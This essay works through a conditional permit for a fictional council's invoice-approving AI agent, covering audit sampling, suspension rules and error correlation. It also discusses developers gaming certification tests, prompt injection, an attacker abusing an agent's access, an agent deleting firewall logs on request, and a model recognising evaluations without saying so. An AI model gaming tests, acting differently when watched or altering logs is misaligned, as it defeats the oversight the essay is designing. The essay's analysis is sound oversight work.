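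### Outdated tests and open-ended uses

Once a test decides who may sell a product, developers will train their systems to pass it. Saparning replies that developers would have to support every score with evidence, regulators could raise the minimums when they noticed gaming, and certificates would expire. An authority could also revoke the certificate of a system whose performance had declined. Saparning describes this revocation as automatic, but someone would first have to measure the decline.

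The AI Act has a similar weakness. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but the discovery of a new kind of prompt injection does not. The Act relies on developers to catch such attacks by monitoring their systems after sale. A permit that expired quickly and required testing against new attacks at each renewal would be safer but more expensive.

General-purpose systems are the hardest case for any permit that lists approved uses. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that their intended purpose and level of risk can be difficult to determine. Saparning's solution is to certify each deployment instead of the model, so an authority would assess only what one hospital does with a chatbot. But a model with 10,000 business customers in high-risk fields could then need 10,000 certificates.

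Limits on access rights or autonomy avoid this problem because they apply regardless of what the user asks for. However, a chatbot with no access rights can tell someone to stop taking a medicine they need. To deal with dangerous advice, an authority would still have to decide which subjects the chatbot may advise on and test it on each of them.

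## A conditional permission worked through with numbers

A permission is much easier to write for an AI agent that does one job than for a general-purpose chatbot, so this example uses an agent that approves suppliers' invoices for a city council. The council, the agent and their figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the guidance and research applied to them are real.

The agent receives 10,000 invoices a month and pays or rejects each one. It makes an error when it pays something the council doesn't owe, pays the wrong amount or rejects a valid invoice. In tests, it erred on 0.6% of ordinary invoices but on 9% of scanned invoices in a foreign language. These scans are its capability gap and make up 8% of the total, or 800 invoices a month. The council's finance department is the deployer. The licensing authority is the city auditor, who does not answer to the finance department.

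### The permission as a table

| Weakness | Evidence | Condition | How it is enforced | How the auditor checks | What triggers suspension | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads foreign-language scans | 90 errors in 1,000 test scans | Clerks process them without seeing the agent's answer | A filter sends them to clerks | 60 foreign-language scans a month | The agent handled 8 or more of the 60 | 6 months |
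| Can misplace a decimal point | 4 cases in testing | No more than $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 per supplier a month | Payment software refuses anything larger | A program compares every payment with bank records | Any payment above a cap | 12 months |
| Can mistake a fraudster for a supplier | Paid 3 of 200 planted fakes | Pay only approved suppliers, at bank accounts a person has verified | Payment software holds the list, which the agent can't edit | The same program | Any payment to another account | 12 months |
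| Errs on ordinary invoices | 60 errors in 10,000 test invoices | Errors on no more than 1% of all invoices | No block in advance | 300 random invoices a month | 8 or more errors | 6 months |
| May gain new weaknesses in an update | Old tests don't cover a new version | Retest before the update goes live | Payment software accepts only the approved version | Version number in the log | Any payment by an untested version | Every update |

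Invoices above the caps go straight to clerks and are not among the 10,000. Without the monthly cap per supplier, someone could split a large false bill into many small ones. The payment software checks the caps and the payee list before every payment, so these limits hold even if an invoice has fooled the agent.

Some security experts would object to this permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cybersecurity agencies, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also says a person should approve any high-impact action first. The council could argue that a payment of up to $5,000 to a known supplier is low-risk because it can usually recover the money, but that argument would fail if the cap were $500,000.

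Australia's technical standard for government AI is less strict about updates than this permission. The Australian Government requires its agencies to test AI systems periodically after deployment, but only recommends regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The council's retest can be much larger than its monthly samples, because the agent can process 10,000 old invoices without paying them. If the agent made 60 errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be just under 0.75%. The council should report the result for foreign-language scans separately, because errors on those could rise while the overall error rate stays low.

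### How many errors the conditions prevent

Without the filter, the agent would make about 55 errors a month on 9,200 ordinary invoices and 72 on the 800 scans, or 127 in total. Suppose the filter sends 95% of the scans to clerks, who make errors on 2% of those they receive.

| Invoices | Number a month | Error rate | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, handled by the agent | 9,200 | 0.6% | 55.2 |
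| Foreign-language scans, handled by clerks | 760 | 2% | 15.2 |
| Foreign-language scans the filter missed | 40 | 9% | 3.6 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.74% | 74.0 |

The filter and the clerks prevent 53 errors a month, or 42% of the total. Three-quarters of the remaining errors, or 55 a month, are on ordinary invoices, which the permission allows the agent to handle alone. Even a perfect filter and perfect clerks would not prevent these. To reduce them, the council needs a better agent or a check on ordinary invoices.

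If the filter catches a share *f* of the scans and the clerks err at a rate *r*, the expected number of errors is 127.2 − 800*f*(0.09 − *r*). The result depends more on the clerks than on the filter, as long as the filter works reasonably well.

| Share of scans the filter catches | Errors if clerks err on 1% | Errors if clerks err on 2% | Errors if clerks err on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 82 | 102 |
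| 95% | 66 | 74 | 97 |
| 99% | 64 | 72 | 96 |

Improving the filter from 95% to 99% prevents only two errors a month, while halving the clerks' error rate from 2% to 1% prevents about eight. The clerks work without seeing the agent's answer. If they instead reviewed its answers and missed 80% of the errors, as inexperienced radiologists did with planted errors, 7.2% of the scans they reviewed would be wrong. The condition would then achieve very little, because the monthly total would be 114 errors.

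The filter can also send clerks invoices that the agent would have handled better. If it diverts 5% of ordinary invoices by mistake, the clerks receive another 460. Assuming they get 2% of these wrong too, the council makes about six more errors a month, and the clerks' workload rises by 60%.

The payment cap limits the cost of errors but not their number. If all 74 errors were false payments at the cap, the council would lose $370,000 in a month. The actual loss should be far smaller, because most invoices are below the cap and some errors only delay a valid payment.

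### How many invoices to check for a breach

A program can check the caps and the payee list by comparing every payment with the bank's records, so the auditor doesn't need to sample payments for this. The filter is harder to check, because someone has to open an invoice to be sure whether it should have gone to a clerk.

Suppose the filter deteriorates until it misses a quarter of the foreign-language scans. The agent then handles 200 invoices a month that it shouldn't, or 2% of the total. Solving the zero-error formula from the Utah pilot for the sample size gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, so the auditor has to check 149 random invoices for a 95% chance of finding at least one that the agent shouldn't have handled. A table that auditors use, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, likewise gives an upper limit of 2.0% for a sample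 of 150 with no deviations.

A sample of 149 works well for breaches that should never happen, because finding one is enough to act on. It works less well for the filter, which misses 40 scans a month even when working as intended. The sample would include at least one of those misses about 45% of the time, so the auditor needs a rule for how many misses are too many.

### When to suspend the agent

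The permission allows an error rate of 1%. Each month the auditor rechecks 300 random invoices, whether handled by the agent or a clerk, and suspends the agent if eight or more are wrong. At a true rate of 1%, the auditor should find three errors on average. The Poisson approximation, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of finding exactly *k* errors as e^(−*λ*)*λ*^*k*/*k*!, where *λ* is 300 times the true rate. The chance of suspension is 1 minus the sum of the chances for zero to seven errors.

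| True error rate | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of suspension in one month | Chance within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74%, all conditions working | 2.2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1%, the tolerated rate | 3 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 1.27%, no filter at all | 3.8 | 4% | 12% |
| 2% | 6 | 26% | 59% |
| 3% | 9 | 68% | 97% |
| 4% | 12 | 91% | 99.9% |

The rule rarely suspends a compliant system in any one month, although a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would have a 13% chance of at least one suspension in a year. The rule detects a 4% error rate quickly but takes longer to detect a 2% rate. It is unlikely to detect a complete failure of the filter, which would add only 53 errors across 10,000 invoices.

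The permission therefore includes a separate check of 60 foreign-language scans, from which the auditor learns much more about the filter than from the other 300 invoices. The auditor can find these scans by looking up suppliers' countries in the purchasing records. The agent will have handled about three of the 60 if the filter works, and about 15 if the filter misses a quarter of them. If the rule is to suspend the agent when it has handled eight or more, a council with a working filter will lose the agent about 1% of the time, and a council whose filter misses a quarter of the scans will lose it about 98% of the time.

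Passing the monthly check is weak evidence that the agent meets the 1% limit. Seven errors in 300 invoices would not trigger a suspension, but McGraw Hill's table gives an upper limit of 4.4% on the error rate for that result. The auditor would have to find no errors in 300 invoices each month to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%. Even with all the conditions working, the council would get that result in only about one month in nine.

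Some auditors require samples with no exceptions. A guide from the US housing department, HUD (2011), does so with samples of 48 items for a tolerable exception rate of 5% and 23 items for a rate of 10%. The council would fail a 48-invoice test about 30% of the time, even though its error rate is far below 5%.

The right threshold also depends on what replaces the agent. If clerks took over all the invoices and erred on 2% of them, the council would have 200 errors a month, more than the agent makes with no conditions. Suspension therefore reduces errors only if the agent's rate has risen above 2%. Eight errors in 300 is 2.7%, so the threshold is reasonable for a council that has only clerks to fall back on. A council that could return to an earlier, well-tested version of the agent might suspend the new one at six errors instead. That would detect a 4% error rate 98% of the time, but would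 also stop a system at the tolerated rate in 8% of months.

### What breaks the arithmetic

Like the Utah bound, the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for auditors of public companies, evaluating a sample concerns only whether it includes a proportionate share of deviations, not how the auditor treats them. If the auditor notices half the errors, a true rate of 4% looks like 2%, and the chance of suspension falls from 91% to 26%.

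Errors may also be correlated. If the agent misreads one supplier's invoice layout, it will probably misread every invoice from that supplier. Suppose the 300 invoices come from 30 suppliers, ten from each, and errors on the same supplier's invoices have a correlation of 0.3. The sample then gives only as much information about the error rate as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent invoices. As a result, the rule stops more compliant systems and misses more bad ones. The auditor can reduce the problem by sampling more suppliers and drawing fewer invoices from each.

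The cheapest remedy for the 55 errors on ordinary invoices is to have a second AI model check the agent's decisions, but correlation weakens this remedy too. If the second model missed 10% of the errors, whatever their cause, about six would remain. If it tended to misread the same documents as the agent and missed 60%, 33 would remain.

Research on other tasks suggests the higher figure deserves attention. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in total. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Adding more models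 may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. None of these studies used invoices, so the council would have to test the second model on invoices the agent got wrong.

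The arithmetic also fails under deliberate attack, because the 0.6% error rate comes from honest invoices, while a fraudster can try different wordings until one works and then reuse it. If 20 of a month's 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, a sample of 300 has only a 45% chance of containing one, and suspension requires eight errors. The caps and the payee list are much better protection. In a scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's excessive access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions appear under the agent's trusted identity. In the invented council, the caps would still limit such an attacker, provided the agent's access didn't let anyone change them.

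The mix of invoices can change too. If the council signs up more foreign suppliers and scans rise from 8% to 16% of the total, expected errors rise from 74 to 88 even with every condition still working. The clerks' workload also doubles. If they hurry and their error rate rises to 5%, the total reaches 134, more than before the council had any conditions. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to set alerts for when a system's live performance differs from its test results, and to reassess risks after model updates. It leaves the numbers to each department. The council could have the software alert the auditor whenever scans exceed 12% of invoices, before errors accumulate.

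A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse outside it, and an invoice agent may have little reason to. But the retest after an update is vulnerable, because a batch of old invoices with payments switched off is easy to recognise. The monthly samples are much safer because the auditor chooses them after the agent has made its decisions, so the agent cannot take extra care with those invoices. If an agent erred on 0.5% of invoices in the retest and 4% in real work, the first monthly sample would probably reveal the difference.

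### Who should hold the records

An audit sample is reliable only if the auditor draws it from complete records. Suppose the agent errs on 4% of invoices and the finance department removes three-quarters of the errors from the log before the auditor sees it. The error rate then appears to be 1%, and the chance of suspension drops from 91% to about 1%. If the department could choose the sample, it could get the same result without falsifying anything.

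The agent should not be able to alter the log. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against the logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its access allows it to.

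Guidance is less definite about keeping the records away from the organisation that uses the agent. The Australian Government's *Statement 4* requires government AI systems to be auditable from end to end. It suggests logging the system version and every modification, including who made it, why, and on whose authority. It lists independent auditing only among the things that end-to-end auditability "may include". In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on AI agents that requires agencies to make a human accountable for agents' decisions, but an accountable official in the finance department still has a reason to want clean results.

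The US standards institute, NIST (2026), heard similar doubts at three workshops it held on monitoring AI systems after release. One participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Others described a lack of incentives to report incidents and a lack of standards for monitoring. NIST collected opinions and did not measure how often companies hide problems, but the council also lacks incentives to report incidents.

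The city auditor should therefore control the log. The payment software would write to it, while the finance department and the developer could read it but not change it. The bank would send its payment records directly to the auditor, who could find any payment missing from the log. The bank would have no record of rejected invoices, so the auditor would also need a count of incoming invoices from the council's mail system. After each month, the auditor would draw the samples at random and recheck the invoices without seeing the original decisions.

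People should also be able to report incidents without going through the finance department. The permission could require the department to report any suspected fraud within two working days, and could also let suppliers, clerks and the bank contact the auditor directly. A supplier has a strong reason to complain if the agent rejects its valid invoice, but may keep quiet if it is overpaid, so complaints cannot replace the random sample.

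These arrangements raise privacy problems and take time. The log contains suppliers' bank details, and NIST notes that privacy law and promises to customers can prevent organisations from sharing such records, so the developer may need a version with those details removed. At ten minutes each, rechecking 360 invoices takes 60 hours a month, about half as long as the clerks spend on foreign-language scans. A smaller council would need almost as many checks. With 1,000 invoices a month instead of 10,000, its auditor would have to check about 138 instead of 149 to have the same chance of finding a 2% breach. Several small councils using the same version of the agent could pool their samples to check its error rate, but each would still have to check its own filter and clerks.
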